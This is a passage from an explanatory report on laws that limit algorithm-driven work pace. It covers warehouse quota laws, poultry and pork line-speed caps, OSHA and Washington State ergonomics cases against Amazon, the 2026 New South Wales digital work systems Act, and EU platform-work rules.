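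Poland's Labour Code limits when employers can raise a work standard. They may do so when better equipment or organization makes the work more productive, but not merely because workers have exceeded the standard through their own effort or skill. Amazon argues that the rule doesn't apply to its Polish warehouses because its targets don't determine piece-rate pay.

The California fine came to almost $2,000 for each of the nearly 3,000 workers affected over six months. In the invented pace model, slowing from 281 items an hour to 225 costs the firm a net $5.06 per worker per shift, or about $660 over six months of five-day weeks. A fine of $2,000 per worker would therefore be enough to make slowing down worthwhile. But a firm can avoid this fine by giving workers their quotas in writing, without slowing the pace.

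Missing notices are also much easier to prove than unsafe quotas. An inspector can establish that a notice is missing by asking for it, but has to know what safe work requires and how long it takes to show that a quota prevents it. The California Labor Commissioner's Office's *AB 701 Legislative Report* counts 168 reports of violations in the law's first year. The most common complaint, in 93 of them, was that a quota prevented compliance with safety standards, while 68 concerned undisclosed quotas.

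The office also wrote to 1,105 warehouse employers that year and received 361 replies. Its investigators visited 654 employers and made 550 demands for documents. The legislature had asked for data on quotas at warehouses with above-average injury rates, but the office did not yet have any when it reported.

None of these figures shows whether injuries fell. Comparing injury rates before and after 2022 wouldn't show whether the law reduced injuries, because the pandemic, new robots and better record-keeping could also have changed the rates. A better test would compare California warehouses that have slightly more than 100 workers with those that have slightly fewer, excluding employers that the law covers because they have 1,000 workers statewide. That test would still provide little evidence about Amazon's much larger buildings.

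### The proposed federal law

The Warehouse Worker Protection Act, which Senator Ed Markey introduced in May 2024, would go further than the state laws. As Fanger describes it, the bill would ban "time off task" tracking and the use of quotas to rank workers against one another. It would also let workers sue over violations and direct OSHA to write an ergonomics standard.

A ban on ranking workers against each other would remove the dispute over whether a relative target is a quota. A ban on timing the gaps between scans would let workers pause without explaining why to a manager, though a pause could still make them miss an hourly quota. The ban on timing might also leave auditors without some of the data they need to link pace to injuries, unless employers could keep those records for safety research but not discipline.

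The bill expired without becoming law when that Congress ended in January 2025. Its supporters introduced it again later that year.

### A numerical cap on the slaughter line

The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the USDA agency that inspects meat, caps the evisceration line at 140 birds a minute in chicken plants that use its newer inspection system. Some plants have waivers to run at up to 175. FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026), a proposal published in February, would raise the cap to 175 for all of these plants, and the turkey cap from 55 to 60. FSIS was still working toward a final rule in July, according to the National Chicken Council's *OIRA Releases 2026 Regulatory Plan and Unified Agenda* (2026).

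For pork, FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System* (2026) proposes to let plants in the newer inspection system choose their own speed if they can control contamination. The agency had removed the cap of 1,106 hogs an hour in 2019, but a federal court in Minnesota restored it in 2021. As FSIS's *Special Alert* (2021) explains, the agency had asked the public how faster lines would affect workers and then failed to consider the answers.

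FSIS now argues that it has no legal authority over plant workers' safety, which is OSHA's responsibility. But OSHA sets no line-speed limit, and Bloomberg Government's *USDA Line Speed Plan Tests Guardrails of Worker Safety Agency* (2026) reports that faster lines would put more pressure on OSHA. FSIS's poultry proposal would also drop a requirement that plants declare each year that they have a programme to monitor working conditions.

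The proposal would define the maximum as the speed at which an inspector can effectively check each carcass. At 140 birds a minute, the inspector has 0.43 seconds per bird, and at 175, 0.34 seconds. This limit protects the inspection, and no cap applies to the workers who cut up the birds further down the line. Opponents also focus largely on food safety. The Consumer Federation of America's *SFC Comments on Swine Line Speed Rule* (2026), for example, warns about foodborne illness from pork.

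The poultry study that FSIS funded found that the load on workers' hands rose with their work rate, not with the speed of the evisceration line. A cap meant to protect workers would therefore limit how many items each person handles per minute. For live hanging, the study's estimate works out to a limit of about 20 birds a minute per worker. The table compares that limit with the present cap, assuming that the hanging and evisceration lines run at the same speed.

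| Birds a minute on the line | Hangers | Birds a minute per hanger | Within the 140 cap? | Within a cap of 20 per hanger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 5 | 28 | Yes | No |
| 140 | 7 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| 175 | 7 | 25 | No | No |
| 175 | 9 | 19.4 | No | Yes |

The present cap allows the hardest job in the table but forbids the easiest. It is easier to check than a limit per worker, because an inspector needs only a stopwatch, whereas a limit per worker requires counting the people at each station throughout the shift. The cap also gives some protection in plants that can't fit or recruit more hangers, because a faster line there means more birds for each person.

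FSIS's middle estimate is that faster chicken lines would bring net benefits of $184 million a year across 58 plants. If that estimate leaves out the cost of extra injuries, and each injury costs $50,000, about 3,700 more injuries a year, or 63 per plant, would cancel the gain. At $160,000 each, 20 more per plant would cancel it. At the industry's recordable rate of 2.4 per 100 workers, a plant with 1,000 workers would have 24 injuries a year, so injuries would have to nearly double to cancel the gain even at the higher cost. However, that rate leaves out much of the pain workers feel, and workers would bear much of the injury cost while producers and shoppers received the gains.

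### How a limit on hours made truckers speed

US truck drivers may drive at most 11 hours in a 14-hour window before they must take ten hours off. For decades many recorded their hours in paper logs, which were easy to falsify. From December 2017 the government required most long-distance trucks to carry an electronic device that logs driving time automatically, and full enforcement began in April 2018.

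*Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (2021), by Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller, compares small trucking firms with the largest ones before and after the US required electronic logging devices, which record drivers' hours. Most of the largest firms already used the devices, so the mandate changed little for them. After the mandate, small firms broke the limits on hours much less often, but they did not have fewer crashes, and inspectors caught their drivers speeding and driving unsafely more often.

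Many drivers earn money by the mile, so a shorter day costs them income unless they drive faster. A driver who used to cover 660 miles in 12 hours averaged 55 miles an hour, and would have to average 60 to cover the same distance in 11. The study can't show each driver's motive, but the increase in speeding fits this explanation well. The shorter day may have prevented some crashes by reducing tiredness and caused others by increasing speed.

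Warehouse rules could shift the strain in a similar way. A law that guarantees a longer break but leaves the daily target unchanged makes people work faster for the rest of the shift. If a law caps only the hourly rate, the employer can lengthen the shift. A picker who handles 281 items an hour for eight hours handles 2,248 items, and one who handles 225 an hour for ten hours handles 2,250. The slower pace gives more recovery between picks, but the arm makes almost the same number of movements that day. A cap on pace therefore also needs a limit on the day's total load.

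### Employers' objections

When California was debating AB 701, retailers warned that it would worsen supply-chain delays and raise prices. Written notices and data requests cost little for a company that already records every scan. A real cap could be expensive, since cutting the rate from 281 to 225 takes about 25% more picking hours for the same orders. Some customers would pay more or wait longer. Those costs are a reason to choose the cap carefully, but delivery is cheap now partly because workers pay for some of the injuries.

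The chicken industry argues that faster lines are safe. The National Chicken Council's *NCC Submits Comments Supporting USDA Proposal to Increase Chicken Line Speeds* (2026) points out that the industry's recordable injury rate has fallen 90% since 1994 and is below the rate of 3.3 per 100 workers for all food manufacturing. It also cites the poultry study's finding that line speed was not linked to a higher risk of musculoskeletal disorders. Both points are fair, but employers' logs are least reliable for slow-onset disorders, and the study found no increase with line speed partly because faster plants had added staff. The proposed rule would not require other plants to add staff.

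A more difficult objection is that nobody knows what the maximum pace should be. Amazon's own analysts could not agree on whether slower picking would prevent injuries, and the same hourly rate is light work with paperbacks and heavy work with cases of water. A single legal maximum low enough to protect people lifting water would also slow paperback picking that is probably safe, while one set for paperbacks would not protect the people lifting water. Legislators could instead set limits by weight and reach, as the NIOSH equation does, but even those would not suit a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old with a bad shoulder equally well.

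## Safety duties that reach the algorithm

A general safety duty requires employers to keep work safe whatever tools they use, so it applies to software that sets a harmful pace just as it applies to an unguarded machine. If a quota of 420 items an hour overloads pickers' shoulders, the employer has to act, even though no rule sets a single maximum pace for everyone. But a regulator who thinks the pace is too fast has to prove it.

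### What a regulator must prove

The main US example is the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA has to use this clause for musculoskeletal disorders because it has no ergonomics rule. It issued one in November 2000, but Congress repealed it four months later.

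To win a case, OSHA must show that the work exposes people to a serious hazard, that the employer or its industry recognized the hazard, and that a feasible remedy would materially reduce it. The remedy can decide the case, as it did in *National Realty v. OSHRC* (1973), where a federal appeals court threw out a citation issued after a foreman died riding on the side of a loader. The court found that the government hadn't spelled out what more the company should have done to prevent such rides, or shown that it would have worked.

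If a warehouse makes people lift a 10 kg box seven times a minute for a full shift, the NIOSH lifting index is almost 2 even under ideal conditions, which is evidence of a hazard. The equation behind the index has been public since the 1990s, so the industry can hardly deny knowing about the risk. Slowing to four lifts a minute would be a remedy, because it brings the index just below 1. But moving the same boxes would take 75% more lifting hours, and the employer will argue that this isn't feasible.

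An employer can't escape the knowledge requirement by refusing to study its own injuries, because it's enough that its industry recognizes the hazard. Feasibility is often the bigger obstacle. In *Secretary of Labor v. Pepperidge Farm* (1997), a case about workers who packed cookies by hand, the commission that hears OSHA appeals accepted that repetitive work could be a recognized hazard. It still dismissed the charges over repetition, because the government hadn't proved that the company could feasibly do more than it already had. Such burdens of proof may help explain why so few of OSHA's warehouse citations concern ergonomics.

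OSHA's current agenda includes a rule that would narrow the general duty clause for "inherently risky professional activities", according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda*. The rule is aimed at work such as stunts and professional sport, so it shouldn't affect warehouses.

### Washington's case against Amazon

Washington State enforces a similar duty through its own Department of Labor & Industries. In November 2020 the department opened an inspection of Amazon's warehouse in DuPont, which had the highest injury rate of any Amazon warehouse in the country, according to The Chronicle's *Hazardous by Design*. The department eventually issued four citations covering three warehouses, in DuPont, Kent and Sumner.

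The Kent citation, from March 2022, is the most explicit about pace. Inspectors spent three days watching more than 50 workers perform 12 tasks, Insurance Journal reported. About 40% of the employees they surveyed had felt pain in the previous seven days, and two-thirds of those had taken medication for it. In *Declaration of Drs. Harrison, Rempel, Adamson in Amazon v Sacks*, outside experts Harrison, Rempel and Harris-Adamson (2023) describe a January 2022 visit to Kent. Harrison and Harris-Adamson later worked on the federal poultry and pork studies.

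The Washington State Department of Labor and Industries' *Citation and Notice of Assessment* (2022) lists 11 items for Amazon's Kent warehouse. Ten each concern a particular process, such as picking or unloading trailers, and the part of the body at risk. The last alleges that Amazon expected "a very high pace of work" without adequate recovery time, and that the company's monitoring and discipline systems were directly connected to musculoskeletal disorders.

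The suggested remedies included lifting equipment, job rotation, planned rest, and a pace for each process based on ergonomic analysis. The order to fix the hazards mattered far more than the fine, which totaled only $60,000 for all 11 items.

The department classed the violation as willful because it had cited Amazon for similar hazards before. Amazon objected because it was still contesting the earlier citations. It also argued in federal court that having to fix hazards during an appeal violated its right to due process. A judge rejected that claim in March 2023, partly because the state had found the conditions unsafe, according to GlobeSt's *Federal Court Rules Amazon Can't Delay Warehouse Safety Upgrade* (2023).

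The citations went to the state's Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals. Judge Stephen Pfeifer dismissed all four in July 2024, after months of testimony. The Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024) reports that he found Amazon's safety programme robust and the department "unpersuasive" in linking high injury rates to specific jobs. Amazon said he also found too little evidence that its pace was hazardous.

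The department asked the full board to review the decision, arguing that it had never prosecuted a case with "even a remotely similar level of injuries". In October 2024 the board refused without giving detailed reasons. The department then said it would appeal to the superior court, but no judgment from that appeal appears to be public. The court decides such an appeal on the record from the 2023 trial, so the state could use the internal Amazon documents that the Senate HELP Committee published in December 2024 only if they were already in that record.

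### Why the evidence on pace fell short

A high injury rate for a whole building doesn't show which job is hurting people, let alone whether the pace or the weight of the boxes is to blame. Injury counts for single jobs are also small. At the union coalition's estimated rate for Amazon, a warehouse with 1,000 workers would have 66 serious injuries a year. Spread evenly over 12 jobs, that is five or six each, and chance alone could easily make one job's count two or ten.

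The pain survey had a similar weakness. If 40% of workers are in pain, something may well be wrong, but attributing the pain to the pace requires a comparison with people who do the same work more slowly. Amazon had far more data than the state, and its Soteria and Core AI teams had disagreed about what the data showed.

The pace item also didn't specify the rate at which the work became unsafe or a rate that would be safe. Another item came closer. According to its summary, the lifting rate in one unloading job exceeded the allowable rate. A narrower charge like that would have based both the hazard and the remedy on the same calculation, though the state would still have had to persuade the judge that exceeding an ergonomic guideline amounts to a serious hazard.

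The dismissal means that the state failed to prove its case. The judge had no test of a slower pace to consider, so the ruling doesn't show that slowing down would fail to prevent injuries. But other regulators may also find that expert observation, worker surveys and a terrible injury record are not enough to prove a case.

### What OSHA settled for

Federal inspectors began visiting Amazon sites in the summer of 2022, and OSHA cited ten of them for ergonomic hazards. Trials were due to run from January to June 2025, according to ISHN's *In first-of-its-kind move, OSHA settles with Amazon over hazardous working conditions*. OSHA and Amazon settled in December 2024 instead.

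OSHA's *Corporate-Wide Stipulation and Settlement Agreement* (2024) left one violation in place, at a warehouse in Waukegan, Illinois, where Amazon had failed to follow its own policies for moving televisions. OSHA withdrew the citation items at the other nine sites. Amazon made no admissions and agreed to pay $145,000, about 85% of the $169,644 that OSHA had originally proposed for all ten sites.

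In return, Amazon promised to assign a trained ergonomics lead to each site, train new workers, assess ergonomic risks every year and put feasible controls in place. Many of these promises are to "continue" things Amazon said it was already doing. The agreement covers several hundred thousand workers, far more than Washington's case did, but it doesn't set a work rate or require Amazon to lower one.

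The agreement treats software as a safety measure. Its list of Amazon's improvements includes algorithms that direct workers to pick and stow between mid-thigh and shoulder height, which spares them some bending and reaching. But nothing in the agreement prevents the time saved from being filled with more picks, which would undo part of the benefit.

It also changes how OSHA handles complaints. If a worker reports an ergonomic hazard, OSHA normally has to notify Amazon first and give it two weeks to respond. If OSHA is satisfied with the response, it won't inspect the site or issue a citation. If Amazon has introduced or is testing measures that would materially reduce the risk, OSHA must show that any further step is feasible and likely to reduce it more. For example, if a worker complained about a quota and Amazon responded with better shelving, OSHA would have to show that a slower pace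 was feasible and likely to reduce the risk further.

By settling, OSHA avoided the risk of losing ten trials, which was real after the ruling in Washington five months earlier. But no judge evaluated its evidence, so the settlement leaves open whether the general duty clause can limit pace. The two-year agreement expires in December 2026 unless the two sides have extended it.

### Washington's second try at an ergonomics rule

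Under a specific rule, the regulator would not have to prove in every case that a hazard exists and that the industry recognizes it. Washington adopted such a rule in 2000. It required employers to identify jobs with risks such as heavy, awkward lifting or highly repetitive motion, reduce exposure in the hazardous jobs, and teach workers basic ergonomics. ISHN reported that the state planned to phase it in over two to five years, beginning with larger employers in the 12 riskiest industries.

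Voters repealed the rule in 2003 and barred the state from writing another. In *SuperValu Holdings v. Department of Labor & Industries* (2006), a case about a grocery warehouse, the state's Supreme Court held that the department could still use the general duty against ergonomic hazards.

In 2023 the legislature restored the power to make ergonomics rules, but with tight limits. The Washington State Department of Labor and Industries may adopt one rule in any 12 months, for a single industry or insurance class, according to its *Industries and Risk Classifications Eligible for Ergonomic Rulemaking* (2025). The class must have more than twice the statewide rate of claims for musculoskeletal disorders that keep people off work. The statewide rate is 4.1 per 1,000 full-time workers, so the threshold is 8.2.

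Washington State is due to adopt an ergonomics rule for airline ground crews before one for fulfilment centres. According to the Washington State Department of Labor and Industries' *Ergonomics Rulemaking*, the formal process for fulfilment centres will start at a future date. As of August 2026, the department had not set an effective date for the airline rule. If it adopted that rule in January 2027, it couldn't adopt one for fulfilment centres before January 2028. Rules can't take effect until at least 120 days after adoption, so the fulfilment centre rule would take effect in about May 2028 at the earliest.

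A weakness of the threshold is that it depends on accepted claims. When choosing a class, the department must consider whether the class's claim rate is falling fast enough to drop below the threshold within three years. An employer that dominates its class, as Amazon probably does here, could therefore avoid a rule either by preventing injuries or by discouraging claims.

### The New South Wales Act

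New South Wales, Australia, passed a law in February 2026 whose safety duties explicitly cover algorithms. LSJ, a journal for the state's lawyers, describes it as Australia's first express safety duty aimed at digital work systems. The *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". A program that assigns pick paths and a delivery app would both clearly count.

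Under section 21A, a business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the allocation of work by a digital system doesn't put a worker's health and safety at risk. It must also consider whether that allocation creates

- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for tracking performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discrimination.

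The second requirement is only a duty to consider, so a warehouse could meet it by considering a quota of 420 items an hour, deciding that it was reasonable and recording the decision. The warehouse could still break the first requirement if the quota endangered people and a safer system was practicable. The Act also amends the general duty to cover any use of a digital work system, which would include a timer that tracks workers without assigning them work.

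Australian regulators also have to address hazard, knowledge and remedy, but the law makes this somewhat easier. It counts what a business ought to know about a risk as well as what it does know. The cost of a precaution comes last, and the test is whether that cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

That test can require a slower pace than a simple comparison of costs and benefits would. In the invented pace model, at 225 items an hour, slowing by one more item loses output worth as much as the injury costs it avoids. At 180, the lost output is worth twice the injury costs avoided. If a court treated a ratio of two to one as grossly disproportionate, the duty would require a pace of 180. The law sets no such ratio, so a firm couldn't calculate its own limit in advance.

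Inspectors can also issue an improvement notice, which is quicker than a prosecution, if they reasonably believe that a business is breaking the law. The business can challenge the notice. Holding Redlich, a law firm, expects notices to play a part in enforcement. It says that the regulator, SafeWork NSW, has committed to engaging about 20 inspectors who specialize in psychological hazards and will also look at digital systems.

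### Letting union officials inspect the software

The most disputed part of the Act concerns union officials with safety entry permits. They could already inspect any work system relevant to a suspected breach, including a digital one, but this is of little use if nobody explains where the software stores its settings. The Act lets them require "reasonable assistance" to access and inspect a digital system if they give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice. A company that refuses can be fined up to A$66,770, according to Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*.

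An official who suspected that the pace in a warehouse was causing injuries could ask to see the required rates and when they had changed. The official must first suspect a breach, perhaps because of complaints or because several workers have sore shoulders. This information could provide evidence that Washington's inspectors would have struggled to gather by watching people work for three days.

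None of this is in force yet, as far as public announcements show. According to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, the Act received assent on 18 February 2026, but only the provisions for preparing guidelines on the inspection power began then. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* sets out two rounds of targeted consultation, followed by four to six weeks of public consultation. The remaining provisions can start no sooner than a month after the guidelines are published. The state's opposition parties have promised to repeal the changes if they win the next election, due in March 2027.

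Business groups fear that union officials will see emails, payroll records and personnel files. Mallesons reports that Parliament removed the word "software" from the definition partly to avoid covering email, and that a business needn't help if doing so would break another law. These changes reduce the risk, but "algorithm" and "automation" are still broad terms. Business NSW's *New Digital Work Systems Laws* also warns that "what is seen can't be unseen", a fair concern about trade secrets. Guidelines that limited inspection to workload, targets and monitoring would address much of what businesses fear.

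Others object that the Act is unnecessary. Mondaq's *Michael Byrnes is quoted in the article The legal implications of the* reports that many commentators argue the old duty already covered algorithms, and that the chair of the Australian Institute of Health and Safety complained that the Act fails to recognize that fatigue is the same whether a person or a machine assigns the task. Both points are correct but incomplete, so the strongest case for the Act is its inspection power. Workers are present when a supervisor speeds them up, but a change to a program may be visible only in its records.

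New South Wales may soon have to revisit its Act, because the minister must review it against Australia's model safety laws if those laws come to cover the same ground. In October 2026 a national safety review proposed protections from AI and workplace surveillance, according to the Australian Council of Trade Unions' *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026).

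### European duties on algorithms

The 1989 Framework Directive on safety and health requires European employers to adapt work to the individual, partly to alleviate "work at a predetermined work-rate". That phrase aptly describes the work of a warehouse picker with a scanner, but the directive sets no maximum rate.

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 is more explicit about software. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Platforms must evaluate the risks of their automated monitoring and decision-making systems, including accidents and ergonomic and psychological risks. They must check that the safeguards suit those risks, and introduce preventive measures. They may not use the systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on platform workers or otherwise endanger their health.

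For a delivery app, this should mean checking whether a rider can meet a deadline without speeding, and allowing for queues and bad weather. The ban on undue pressure applies even when the measures needed are impracticable or expensive, so as written it is stricter than section 21A. But inspectors and courts will have to decide how much pressure is undue.

The health provisions protect only people with an employment relationship. The directive requires countries to presume one where the facts show that the platform controls the work, but riders who are truly self-employed don't get this protection. Most warehouse workers don't either, because their employers aren't labour platforms. These workers have to rely on the general duty from 1989.

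In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management for workplaces in general, with rules on health and safety, transparency and human oversight. The Commission can decline, but it must give its reasons.

### Programming safety into the software

Adrián Todolí-Signes, a labour law scholar at the University of Valencia, argues in *Making algorithms safe for workers* (2021) that assessing the risks of such software isn't enough. A human supervisor who assigns work is expected to notice when it becomes dangerous. If an employer gives that job to a program, he argues, the law should require the employer to build the prevention of occupational risks into it.

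A tool like Amazon's load balancer makes decisions too quickly for anyone to review them all. That is a good reason to build a limit on each worker's accumulated load into the program, where it would apply to every decision.

But a duty to program safety in doesn't define what counts as safe. An employer could set a limit so high that it never affected anyone, or use each safety improvement to make room for faster work, as Soteria's optimized plan did. So the duty would work best if a regulator could check the limit and the employer had to justify raising it.

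### A flexible duty or a fixed limit

A regulator can prove a violation much more easily under a fixed limit. Washington opened its Kent inspection in September 2021, and when the board made its final decision in October 2024, three years later, the state had no enforceable limit on pace. With a numerical limit, an inspector would only have to check the warehouse's records against that limit. The state would still need evidence to justify the number, but only once instead of in every case.

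A single cap on pace slows light, safe work along with heavy work, whereas a safety duty can target the tasks that hurt people. But a duty leaves firms unsure whether a given pace is legal until a regulator or judge decides. Amazon can afford ergonomists and lawyers to argue the point, but a small warehouse operator might well prefer a numerical limit.

A duty adapts better to new technology than specific rules do. It covers a scheduling tool nobody had imagined when the law was passed, and an employer that obeys an hourly cap by lengthening the shift. Washington, by contrast, can add only one ergonomics rule a year.

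A legislature could combine the two by presuming that an employer who keeps within a numerical limit has met its duty. Australian law already has something similar, since courts can treat an approved code of practice as evidence of what is reasonably practicable. Suppose a code set a maximum lifting index of 1 for boxes and used ACGIH's limit for the hands. An employer within both limits would normally have met its duty, while one that exceeded either would have to show that its work was safe anyway, for instance because workers did the task for only a few minutes a day.

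A presumption that any pace above the limit is unsafe would move the burden of proof to the employer, which has the data. In the Kent case, the state had three days of observation, while Amazon had years of scans. Employers could fairly object that they can't prove a pace safe when the science is this uncertain, and that the presumption would punish them for that uncertainty. To address this, a regulator could let a firm above the limit keep its pace for a fixed period while outside examiners ran a trial of a slower one. It would fine only firms that refused the trial or ignored its result.
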